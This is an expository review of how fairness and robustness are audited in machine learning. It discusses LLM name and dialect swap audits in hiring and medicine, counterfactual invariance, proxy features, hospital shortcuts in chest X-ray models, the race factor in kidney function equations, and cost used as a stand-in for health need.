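| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 |

Seven of the 13 clearly favoured Black names, two did so weakly, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women. Gao and colleagues think developers' efforts to reduce bias through training caused the reversal, but they did not test this. The evidence for the older pattern comes from a single model.

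Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no reliable difference. They combined 40 names with 12 profiles each from hiring, lending and emergency medicine, and asked five recent models to rate, decide on or rank the applicants. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.2. Both audits included Qwen3.5-397B, but Vohra and Ravikiran averaged over five models and used different applications, so the two results don't directly conflict.

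The way an audit presents applicants can matter as much as their names. When the models ranked four applicants, being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 positions, about twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. When the four applications differed only in the names, the models always ranked them equally and, when asked afterwards, described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked applications equally when only a hobby differed, so the equal rankings do not necessarily mean that the models were concealing a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore estimated the effects on ranking from applications of varying quality, which the models described as a fairness test only 2% of the time.

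The two researchers also nearly reported a false reversal. In one set of reworded prompts, Black names scored 0.32 points lower than White names, but the Black names happened to be on weaker applications, and an attribute swap is informative only if everything else stays the same. On the same applications, the new wording accounted for a difference of 0.01 points.

### Flips, noise and direction in medical advice

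Emergency departments sort patients by urgency, a process called triage. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five models on 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions based on records from a Boston hospital. Both versions had the same complaint, vital signs and medication, but the second changed the patient's gender and first name. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two versions received different levels of urgency. The models also assessed the same pairs with name, age and gender removed:

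| Model | Flip rate after the swap | Flips that made the woman less urgent, per flip that made the man less urgent | Flip rate with name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |

Young and Matthews treat a flip rate above 5% as evidence of sensitivity to gender, but the last column casts doubt on this. Without name, age and gender, the two versions of a pair should be identical, so the remaining flips are probably noise from the model answering the same question differently on different occasions. Compared with this noise, the flip rate is good evidence of sensitivity only for Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1-Nano. However, removing age also makes the cases vaguer, which could itself make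 answers less stable.

The direction of the flips is more informative, because noise should favour neither gender. DeepSeek-V3.1's flips were evenly balanced when it had no demographic information, but after the swap more than two thirds of them rated the woman as less urgent. For chest pain, 91 flips rated the woman as less urgent and 10 rated the man as less urgent. A comparison of groups would have missed this, because among patients the model rated equally urgent, hospital admission rates for women and men never differed by more than 1.3 percentage points.

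The same researchers found almost no racial or sex bias in pain treatment. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models, some of them in several settings, six emergency cases and 50 cases written by a clinician. Each patient appeared as a man and a woman of each of four races, with race and sex either stated or implied by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. In the clinician-written cases, no average pain rating differed by more than 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Six comparisons were significant under a weaker correction within one model. In all six, Black patients received higher pain ratings or more opioids, whereas American doctors have tended to do the opposite.

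This audit measured noise by sending the same prompt several times. Ministral 3, one of the smaller models, changed its pain rating in 35% of these repetitions. Across all models, replacing the White man with another patient changed answers only slightly more often than repeating the prompt did. The choice of model mattered far more. The White man received the higher opioid dose in 6% of one model's answers and 93% of another's.

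The two medical results are compatible. DeepSeek-V3.1's imbalance in triage is about 4% of all pairs, and the pain audit, with only 56 cases, could not rule out differences of that size in opioid decisions. The pain audit also used different models and a different task. In a pilot, some models copied the patient's pain rating, which prevented any bias from appearing, so the researchers removed the rating.

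Swapping one group for another shows only the difference in how a model treats them. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) instead starts from a description that mentions no social attribute and adds one phrase at a time. This baseline shows whether the model treats one group worse than an unspecified patient or the other group better.

### Dialect as a cue

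A person's name is a weaker cue to race than the way they write. Sociolinguists have long used a technique called matched guise, in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects and judge the speakers. Researchers now give language models pairs of messages that say the same thing in African American English and Standard American English, and ask the models about the writers.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises the best-known result, by Hofmann and colleagues. Language models described African Americans fairly positively when the prompt stated their race, but judged writers negatively when only their dialect suggested their race. The gap was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training had included human feedback. An audit whose prompts state race may therefore miss a bias that affects real users, who rarely mention their race.

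More recent tests also find effects of dialect:

- *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of them preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Depending on the model and data, 15% to 53% of message pairs received different sentiment labels.
- Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin in a test of judgements about housing, and found bias linked both to race and to the prestige of the variety.
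- *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports more bias when a model compares two messages than when it rates each alone. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such difference for names.

A dialect swap is harder to carry out than a name swap because someone has to rewrite the whole message. Hofmann and colleagues used tweets that crowdworkers had translated into Standard American English. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) argues that this dataset does not seem to measure what auditors want to measure, and that they should not use it for audits. If a translator also makes an angry tweet calmer, a model may respond to the change in tone rather than the dialect. This weakens the evidence from these tweet pairs, though not necessarily from newer datasets.

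### Counterfactual invariance

An audit finds out whether predictions change, but a developer would like to train a model whose predictions don't. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define this goal precisely. Let Z be an attribute that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the input we would have seen if Z had been z and nothing else had been different. A model f is counterfactually invariant if

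f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Nobody can check this in ordinary data, which contain each person with only one value of Z. But invariance implies a pattern that researchers can check, and the pattern depends on the direction of causation:

| How the data arise | What an invariant model must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the target influences the features | Among cases with the same target, predictions are independent of Z |
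| Causal: the features influence the target, and a hidden confounder links Z to the target | Predictions are independent of Z overall |

Fairness researchers call the first condition equalised odds and the second demographic parity. The first condition also applies when the features influence the target but Z is linked to the target only through how the data were selected, provided that link is purely spurious.

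Enforcing the wrong condition can make a model worse. In the earlier example, a symptom appears in 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people, and we assume these rates are the same for both sexes. In the training hospital, 80 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men are sick. A model that relies on the symptom alone classifies 72 + 2 = 74 women and 18 + 8 = 26 men as sick. It is invariant, because changing a patient's sex would not change the symptom, and it is right for 90% of patients. It also satisfies the anti-causal condition, because it detects 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients in both sexes.

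Suppose a developer requires the model to classify equally many women and men as sick. To reach 50 each, the model could classify 24 of the 74 women with the symptom as healthy and 24 of the 74 men without it as sick. Its predictions would then depend on sex, which is what the developer wanted to prevent. Accuracy would fall to 67% in the training hospital. In a new hospital where half of the patients of each sex are sick, accuracy would be 77%, while the model based on the symptom alone would still reach 90%.

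The opposite mistake is possible when the features cause the target. Suppose readers vote a review helpful if it is well written or if it is about a book, since book buyers vote generously. Book reviews also tend to be more positive. Among reviews with many votes, the negative ones are then better written on average, because fewer of them are about books. A model that rates only writing quality will therefore give them higher scores on average than the positive ones. This model would fail the condition for anti-causal data even though it is invariant to sentiment.

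Veitch and colleagues tested both conditions by adding them as penalties when training the language model BERT on Amazon reviews. In one anti-causal task, the model had to tell from a review whether the product was clothing, and the researchers then swapped positive and negative adjectives. The penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to the swap, and the wrong one made them more sensitive. When the researchers reversed the link between sentiment and the target in a causal task, the model trained without a penalty did worse than chance. Models with the right penalty did much better, though they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

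They also prove that, under certain conditions, the most accurate invariant model in the training domain is also the most accurate invariant model in the new one. The result requires the causal relations and the overall frequency of the target to stay the same, so it would not cover a move from a specialist clinic to a general practice with far fewer sick patients. An invariant model may discard information that would have been useful in every domain. A model can also pass the test on the data without being invariant, because the test compares groups, while invariance is defined for individual people.

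### Deleting an attribute leaves its proxies

A simpler way to make a model ignore an attribute is to delete it from the data. This fails if other features predict the attribute. In an invented example, a company has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, all equally qualified. In the past it hired 60% of A and 30% of B. Most of A live in the north of the city and most of B in the south:

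| | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Hired in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | 90 | 10 | 54 + 3 = 57% |
| **South** | 10 | 90 | 6 + 27 = 33% |

The company deletes the group and trains a model on the district alone, which gives northerners a score of 57% and southerners 33%. The average score for A is 0.9 × 57 + 0.1 × 33 = 54.6%, and the average for B is 35.4%, so about two thirds of the old gap of 30 points remains. If the company invites everyone with a score above 50%, it invites 90 people from A and 10 from B, which makes the gap much larger than before.

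Swapping the group would not reveal this, because the group is no longer an input and changing it cannot affect the output. A name swap that leaves the address the same would miss it too. The proxy may also change its meaning elsewhere. In a city where both districts have the same mix of the two groups, the model would still prefer northerners, although living in the north would no longer indicate how the company had treated people like them.

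Text contains many more proxies than a table does. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith tried to weaken the links between thousands of single words and the labels in several language datasets. In one dataset, 2,368 of the 2,381 training examples containing "nobody" were contradictions. The researchers gave unusual examples more weight until most words predicted the labels less well. Models trained on the reweighted data were somewhat less biased, but they still did better when a word came with its usual label, possibly because the new weights had strengthened the links between labels and pairs of words. The study looked at ordinary words rather than marks of race or sex, but a deleted attribute can similarly survive in combinations of features.

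### Separating an attribute's statistics from its social meaning

When a swap changes a prediction, the model may have learned a pattern from the local data or an association from its earlier training. For example, a language model that predicts unemployment from 40 past cases could rate women's risk higher because the women in those cases were unemployed more often than the men, or because of how its training text describes women and work. In a new domain, local examples can correct a pattern that no longer holds, but they may not remove an association with the word "women".

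Combining the relabelling tests with a random reordering of values could separate the two. The following two-by-two design is a construction for this purpose, not a method taken from one of the studies:

| | Real values | Permuted values |
|---|---|---|
| **Real name** | "sex: female", as recorded | "sex: female", taken from a random other person |
| **Neutral name** | "feature 4: B", as recorded | "feature 4: B", taken from a random other person |

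A neutral name keeps the statistics and removes the social meaning. Permuting the values among the 40 people keeps the social meaning but breaks the link with unemployment. In each of the four versions, the researcher would then swap the entry for some new cases and record how far the predicted risk changes. These are some possible results, in invented percentage points:

| Real name, real values | Neutral name, real values | Real name, permuted values | Neutral name, permuted values | Likely explanation |
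|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | The model learned the pattern from the examples |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | The model relies on the meaning of the word |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Both contribute |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | The word stops the model from using a pattern in the data |
| 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 | The meaning of the word cancels the pattern |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | The model reacts to any change in that field |

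An ordinary audit would find no effect in the fourth and fifth rows, but in both, the model would use sex if it appeared under another name. In the fifth, it would also treat women and men differently wherever the local data showed no pattern.

Existing studies cover parts of the design. The hiring and medical audits use real names and give the model no past outcomes, so they come closest to real names with permuted values. In *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning*, Openja, Laberge and Khomh (2023) exchange the values of a feature, alone or together with features it influences, and measure how far the predictions shift. But they do this after the model has already learned the real pattern in training. The nearest example of neutral names with real values is Silvestri and colleagues' test for memorised data, which replaced words such as "female" with codes.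 It also disguised all the other columns, so it does not isolate sex. None of these studies covers the fourth cell for a social attribute or compares all four cells in the same model.

The design also has practical problems. Other columns may reveal what "feature 4" means, for example by listing a pregnancy. With only 40 cases, a random order will often leave some correlation by chance, so the researcher would have to repeat the test with many random orders. A conventional model that never reads column names would give the same result in both rows of the design.

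### Objections and replies

Some swaps produce implausible patients, so Young and Matthews left 22 cases, such as pregnancies and prostate complaints, out of their triage audit. Subtler mismatches can still arise. When they changed the gender but kept the name, they produced patients such as a 59-year-old man called Keisha. In this test, DeepSeek-V3.1 still rated women as less urgent more often than men, at a ratio of 1.57 compared with 2.15 for the full swap, but Gemini-3-Flash's imbalance disappeared. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) avoids names and changes only the pronouns in medical questions.

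In medicine, even when a swap is plausible, a changed answer may be correct, because sex and age can be good reasons to treat people differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asks models to make the smallest plausible change to a case that would alter the right answer. Doubling a patient's weight, for example, doubles the dose of heparin, a blood thinner. In another case, a model changed a 24-year-old man to a woman, and an automated judge gave the change full marks for plausibility even though the answer stayed the same. Auditors need clinicians to confirm that the attribute is irrelevant to the case before calling a flip a mistake. Young and Matthews accordingly describe their flips as disagreements, not as proven harm.

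Names raise a different problem because they can also suggest a person's class or age. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design cannot separate race from the social class that a name suggests. A single unusual name can also skew the results. In the pain audit, Gemma 3 seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White men, Greg Baker. The others scored only 0.01 points higher on average than the second, Todd Walsh. Using many names per group keeps one name from skewing the results, but it doesn't separate race from class, since most of a group's typical names may suggest the same class. Still, if a model rejects an applicant called Jamal because of his name, he is at a disadvantage whether the cause is the race or the class that the name suggests.

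The most fundamental objection comes from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's constitutive view, which holds that the social patterns surrounding sex are part of what sex is. If they are right, the test cannot change sex alone while keeping everything else the same, so it cannot measure "the effect of sex". It can still show that a model treats two descriptions with identical medical facts differently, for example by rating chest pain as less urgent when the patient is "female". The objection is stronger when a model passes the test, because the model may still disadvantage women through their job histories or the way they describe their symptoms, which the swap left unchanged.

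## Evidence from hospitals and public services

Waterbirds and the swapped résumés show how models behave on data that researchers have altered. Hospitals provide evidence from unaltered data because they keep records of real patients and their outcomes.

### Chest X-ray models that recognise the hospital

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network in Indiana. They trained the same type of neural network on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and tested each version on new patients. They measured AUC, which is how reliably a model ranks images with pneumonia above images without it (0.5 is chance).

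| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, mixed | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on images from both hospitals had by far the highest AUC, 0.931, but its advantage appeared only when the test mixed images from the two. On each hospital's images separately, it was no better than the model trained at that hospital alone. At Mount Sinai, 34% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. As a result, about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of those without. Ranking images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUC of 0.861.

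A neural network can easily learn this rule. When Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital, it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal tokens made this easier, but covering them would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the models to use the hospital as a shortcut, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the cases were divided differently between the hospitals:

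| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC at the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the pneumonia rates at the two training hospitals differed, the better the model did at those hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. This is the best evidence in the study, because Zech and colleagues set the rates themselves and kept the hospitals the same. The size of the loss is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The joint model scored 0.815 there, with a 95% interval from 0.745 to 0.885. The models trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at home.

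Using data from one hospital does not remove the shortcut either. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards on more than 6,000 images without error. The emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer, and the archive stored their images with the colours inverted. Pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41%) than emergency patients (33%), so the type of scanner was predictive of the disease. Zech and colleagues noticed the inverted colours only when they looked through the images by hand.

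They give two reasons for Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate. Most of its images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. In addition, the software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as pneumonia whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. The pneumonia label was therefore broader at Mount Sinai than elsewhere, and comparing the hospitals cannot separate the effect of the broader label from the effect of sicker patients.

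Some shortcuts still work in a new hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a drain, and a model may learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. Because doctors everywhere use drains, the model might be just as accurate when tested at another hospital. But a patient who has just reached the emergency department and still needs the diagnosis has no drain yet. A missing drain therefore means something different before and after treatment, even within one hospital. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) studies this shortcut and cites tests across four large X-ray collections in which no network design was consistently robust to a change of domain.

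Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* that models for detecting COVID-19 were accurate on X-rays from the sources used in training but performed poorly on X-rays from other sources. They attribute this to features such as the make of the X-ray machine and the position of the patient.

X-ray models can also learn to recognize social categories. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a leading model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients across five public datasets, and that the gaps were larger than those of radiologists. The model's internal representation also contained far more information about race than radiologists could extract from the same images. This doesn't prove that race caused the errors, since the groups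 may also differ in age, illness or image quality. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied demographic shortcuts in six X-ray datasets from around the world. They could correct the unfairness within the training data, but the corrected models were not reliably the fairest on data from other sources.

### Accuracy on the line

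In the experiment with unequal pneumonia rates, the models with the highest scores at the training hospitals had the lowest scores in Indiana. If this were usual, a hospital could not choose a model by its accuracy at the training hospitals. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that on most of the image tasks they studied, models that were more accurate in the training domain were also more accurate in a new domain. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy in the new domain against its accuracy in the training domain. After they stretched both axes near 0% and 100%, the points lay close to a straight line. For satellite images from later years, the line explained 98% of the variation between models.

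Models usually lost accuracy in the new domain, but their accuracy there rose roughly linearly with their accuracy in the old one, so the best model in the old domain was generally among the best in the new one. Many researchers concluded that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, because a model that relies on one should gain accuracy in the old domain and lose it in the new one.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On slides of breast cancer tissue, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and the models that depended on the stain could not be identified from their accuracy at the training hospitals.

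Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that an average over all new cases can hide the problem. They trained 1,800 models on four X-ray collections to decide whether an image shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

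1. Record which models classify each new image correctly.
2. Choose a number of images, such as 5,000.
3. Using 60% of the models, search for the set of 5,000 images on which accuracy falls most consistently as accuracy in the old domain rises.
4. Choose the search settings with another 20% of the models, and measure the correlation on the remaining 20%.

| Number of new images | Correlation on the selected images | Correlation on randomly chosen images |
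|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −0.98 | 0.86 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 |
| All 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

On 55,000 images, or 77% of the total, the models that were better in the old domain thus tended to be worse, although they were better overall. (The paper gives this correlation as −0.60 in one place and −0.46 in another.) An invented example with 1,000 new images shows how both can be true:

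| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the old hospital | 80% | 90% |
| Correct in a group of 770 new images | 600 (78%) | 580 (75%) |
| Correct in the other 230 new images | 100 (43%) | 200 (87%) |
| Correct in all 1,000 new images | 700 (70%) | 780 (78%) |

Model B is better overall because it does much better on the smaller group and only about three points worse on the larger one. A correlation shows the direction of the difference between models, not its size, so even a correlation of −0.99 may involve only small losses. MIT EECS's own account, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. The correlations don't show this, because a general tendency across hundreds of models does not determine where the single best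 model ranks.

It is also uncertain what the selected images have in common. Salaudeen and colleagues chose them for the negative correlation, so finding it in the selected set is not surprising. The correlation also held in models that were not used in the search, which is more informative, although it was somewhat weaker when those models had a different type of architecture. This rules out a quirk of particular models, but it does not identify a spurious feature.

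Incorrect labels could produce the same pattern. If software misreads a report and labels a healthy chest as abnormal, a better model is more likely to be marked wrong on that image. Salaudeen and colleagues checked for this by measuring the correlation on the images that models misclassified most often. They report that it was close to zero, which is true of most of their datasets, but it was −0.44 for the 7,500 most misclassified X-rays. Difficult or mislabelled images may therefore explain part of the result. Errors in the training labels can matter too. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that adding enough wrong labels to a version of Colored MNIST turned the correlation between old and new accuracy from positive to negative. In a related experiment, the correlation stayed positive if training stopped before the models had memorised the errors.

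The evidence about patient groups is indirect. Patients with certain less common conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, made up 61% of all the new images by the paper's count and 68% of the selected ones. Sex, race and the presence of medical devices also differed significantly. But a group can be more common in the selected set without being the reason for the errors. A direct test would compare the models' accuracy within each group. Worst-group training also requires named groups, which a list of 55,000 images does not provide. Salaudeen and colleagues are accordingly cautious in the published abstract, writing that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of averaging, where the preprint had "often".

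A hospital that has no diagnoses for its new images cannot calculate a model's accuracy on them. It could instead measure how often pairs of models agree, since agreement usually follows the same line as accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that this fails when a spurious correlation is present. The relation then becomes curved and agreement lies above accuracy, so a hospital that relied on agreement would overestimate accuracy.

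### The race coefficient in kidney equations

Kidney medicine uses a simpler model with only a few inputs, which once included the patient's race. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring GFR directly is laborious, so doctors usually estimate it from the level of creatinine in the blood. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove, so a high level suggests that the kidneys are failing, but it may also mean that the patient is muscular.

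In the data behind the 2009 version of the CKD-EPI equation, Black participants had higher creatinine than White participants with the same measured GFR. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the difference was 15.9% and that the investigators suggested greater muscle mass as the reason. The equation therefore multiplied its GFR estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. The older MDRD equation used a factor of about 1.21.

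Two studies compared these estimates with measured GFR in Black people in different countries, in mL per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface:

| | Healthy adults in Kinshasa (MDRD) | Black Americans with reduced kidney function (CKD-EPI) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured GFR | 92.0 | 31.8 |
| Estimate with the race factor | 105.5 | 34.9 |
| Estimate without it | 87.2 | 30.1 |

The first column comes from *Performance of glomerular filtration rate estimation equations in Congolese healthy adults*, which describes 93 randomly selected residents of Kinshasa. The equation overestimated their GFR by 13.5 points with the race factor and underestimated it by 4.8 points without it. In the American data, from *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, the equation overestimated GFR by 3.1 points with the factor and underestimated it by 1.7 points without it.

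The two studies used different equations and people with very different kidney function, so the difference between 13.5 and 3.1 does not isolate the effect of moving to another continent. As a share of measured GFR, the overestimates are 15% and 10%. Other research still supports the conclusion that the factor does not suit African populations. *Comparison of equations for estimating glomerular filtration rate* notes that doctors had simply extended the African American correction to Black Africans, although studies of African kidney patients suggested that it might not be appropriate. The developers of CKD-EPI also tried an equation with four racial categories instead of two. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that this equation's errors approached 30 to 35 points in groups from Japan and South Africa.

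This is concept shift in a socially meaningful feature. The value "Black" appears in both American and Congolese records, but the link between creatinine and GFR that it is meant to capture depends on muscle, diet and other factors that the equation leaves out. In the American data, race stood in for an average difference in these factors. There was no reason to expect the same difference in Kinshasa, where the participants' mean body surface area was 1.68 m², slightly below the standard 1.73 m².

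In the United States, people objected to the race factor mainly because of its consequences. A patient can begin to collect waiting time for a kidney transplant once the estimated GFR falls to 20. If the equation gives 18 without the factor, a White patient qualifies, but a Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex gets 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 and does not. The Black patient qualifies only when the estimate without the factor falls to 17.3. If that estimate falls by 2 points a year, the Black patient qualifies more than a year later than the White patient. Critics also pointed out that race is a social category with no agreed test, so a patient with one Black parent could receive either estimate.

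Defenders of the factor replied that underestimating GFR also does harm. Doctors usually stop metformin, a common diabetes drug, when GFR is below 30, and they reduce the doses of many other drugs. A Black patient whose true value is 32 but whose estimate is 28 may lose a useful treatment. People whose GFR is underestimated can also be turned down as kidney donors or diagnosed with kidney disease they don't have.

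In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new CKD-EPI equation without race. Its developers, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, had fitted it again to the data of Black and non-Black people together, instead of just deleting the factor. They found these median errors in people whose data they had not used for fitting:

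| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new equation's typical error was about as large as before for Black participants, but in the opposite direction, and it was larger for everyone else. The case for the change therefore rests on a judgement about which errors do more harm and on the objection to sorting patients by race, not on greater accuracy. Deleting the race factor without refitting the equation would have given Black patients worse estimates. Inker and colleagues got more accurate results by adding cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle. This replaces race with a measurement closer to what race stood for, but it requires another blood test.

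Later evidence on the effects is mixed. In 2023 the American transplant network began requiring hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old equations had delayed. In Europe, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* applied the old and new equations to a multi-ethnic population. The new equation raised the share of people of Ghanaian and African Surinamese descent classified as having kidney disease and lowered it in the other groups. Only about 1% of people in any group changed category, since most healthy people are far from the threshold. Because the reported comparison is between two estimates, it cannot show which classification was right.

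### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

Removing a socially charged feature does not help if the variable the model is trained to predict is itself distorted. Many American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. Need is hard to measure, so developers often train the software to predict what a patient's care will cost.

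In an invented example, a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic illness on patients in group A but $1,500 on patients in group B, who live further from a clinic and see doctors less often. A model predicts each patient's annual cost, and the system admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000. Even if every prediction is correct, patients in A need three illnesses to qualify and patients in B need four.

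Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found this pattern in a widely used commercial product. The software did not receive the patient's race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers attribute the disparity to unequal access to care, which led the health system to spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients.

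The researchers could discover the problem only because they had both the risk scores and health data, such as laboratory results. Tests of accuracy alone would have missed it, because the model predicted cost accurately and might have been just as accurate in another state with the same inequality. Changing a patient's race in the data would not have revealed it either. A causal model of cost would have the same fault, because poor access to care does cause low cost.

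When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the disparity fell by 84%. This is good evidence that the choice of target was the main cause, because they changed the target and kept the patients the same. The size of the disparity in need is less clear, because people with little access to doctors may have undiagnosed illnesses that are missing from their records. The comparison of patients also comes from a single health system, although other systems used the same kind of software.

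Public agencies that predict what is easiest to record run the same risk. A labour office might want to know which clients will find work, but its files may only show who leaves the unemployment register. Some people leave because they have found a job, and others because they have stopped looking. If older clients stop looking more often, even a model that perfectly predicts who leaves the register will rate them as doing well and direct help to younger people.

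### When hospitals change their records

A model can also fail because the hospital stores the same facts in a new way. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) lists differences in coding between record systems among the causes of failure in clinical prediction models.

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured the size of such a loss. They used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital that had replaced its record system in 2008. The old system stored heart rate under one item number and the new system under another. A model trained on the old number finds an empty column after the change, although nurses are still measuring every patient's heart rate. The researchers trained models on earlier years, tested them on later ones, and then repeated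 the test after experts had grouped the item numbers into clinical concepts such as "heart rate":

| Prediction | Fall in AUC with raw item numbers | Fall in AUC with clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Length of stay | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Remapping avoided about four fifths of the loss in predicting death. Both columns cover the same patients and years, so changes in the population or in medical care cannot explain the difference between them. Those changes, or mistakes in the mapping, may explain the remaining loss of 0.06. Unlike renaming a column, the new record system moved the values themselves, so someone had to specify where the model's inputs were now stored.

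Remapping codes works when two codes mean the same thing, but it cannot fully correct for a change such as the move from ICD-9 to ICD-10, where one old code may correspond to several new ones and doctors may use the new codes differently.

A successful model may reduce its own measured accuracy. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients as likely to die, and 60 of them would have died without treatment. If doctors respond to the warning and save 30 of those 60, only 30 of the 100 will die. The tool will seem less accurate, and a developer who retrains it on the new records may train it to underestimate the risk to similar patients. Ploddi and colleagues mention this as another reason a model's performance can decline over time.

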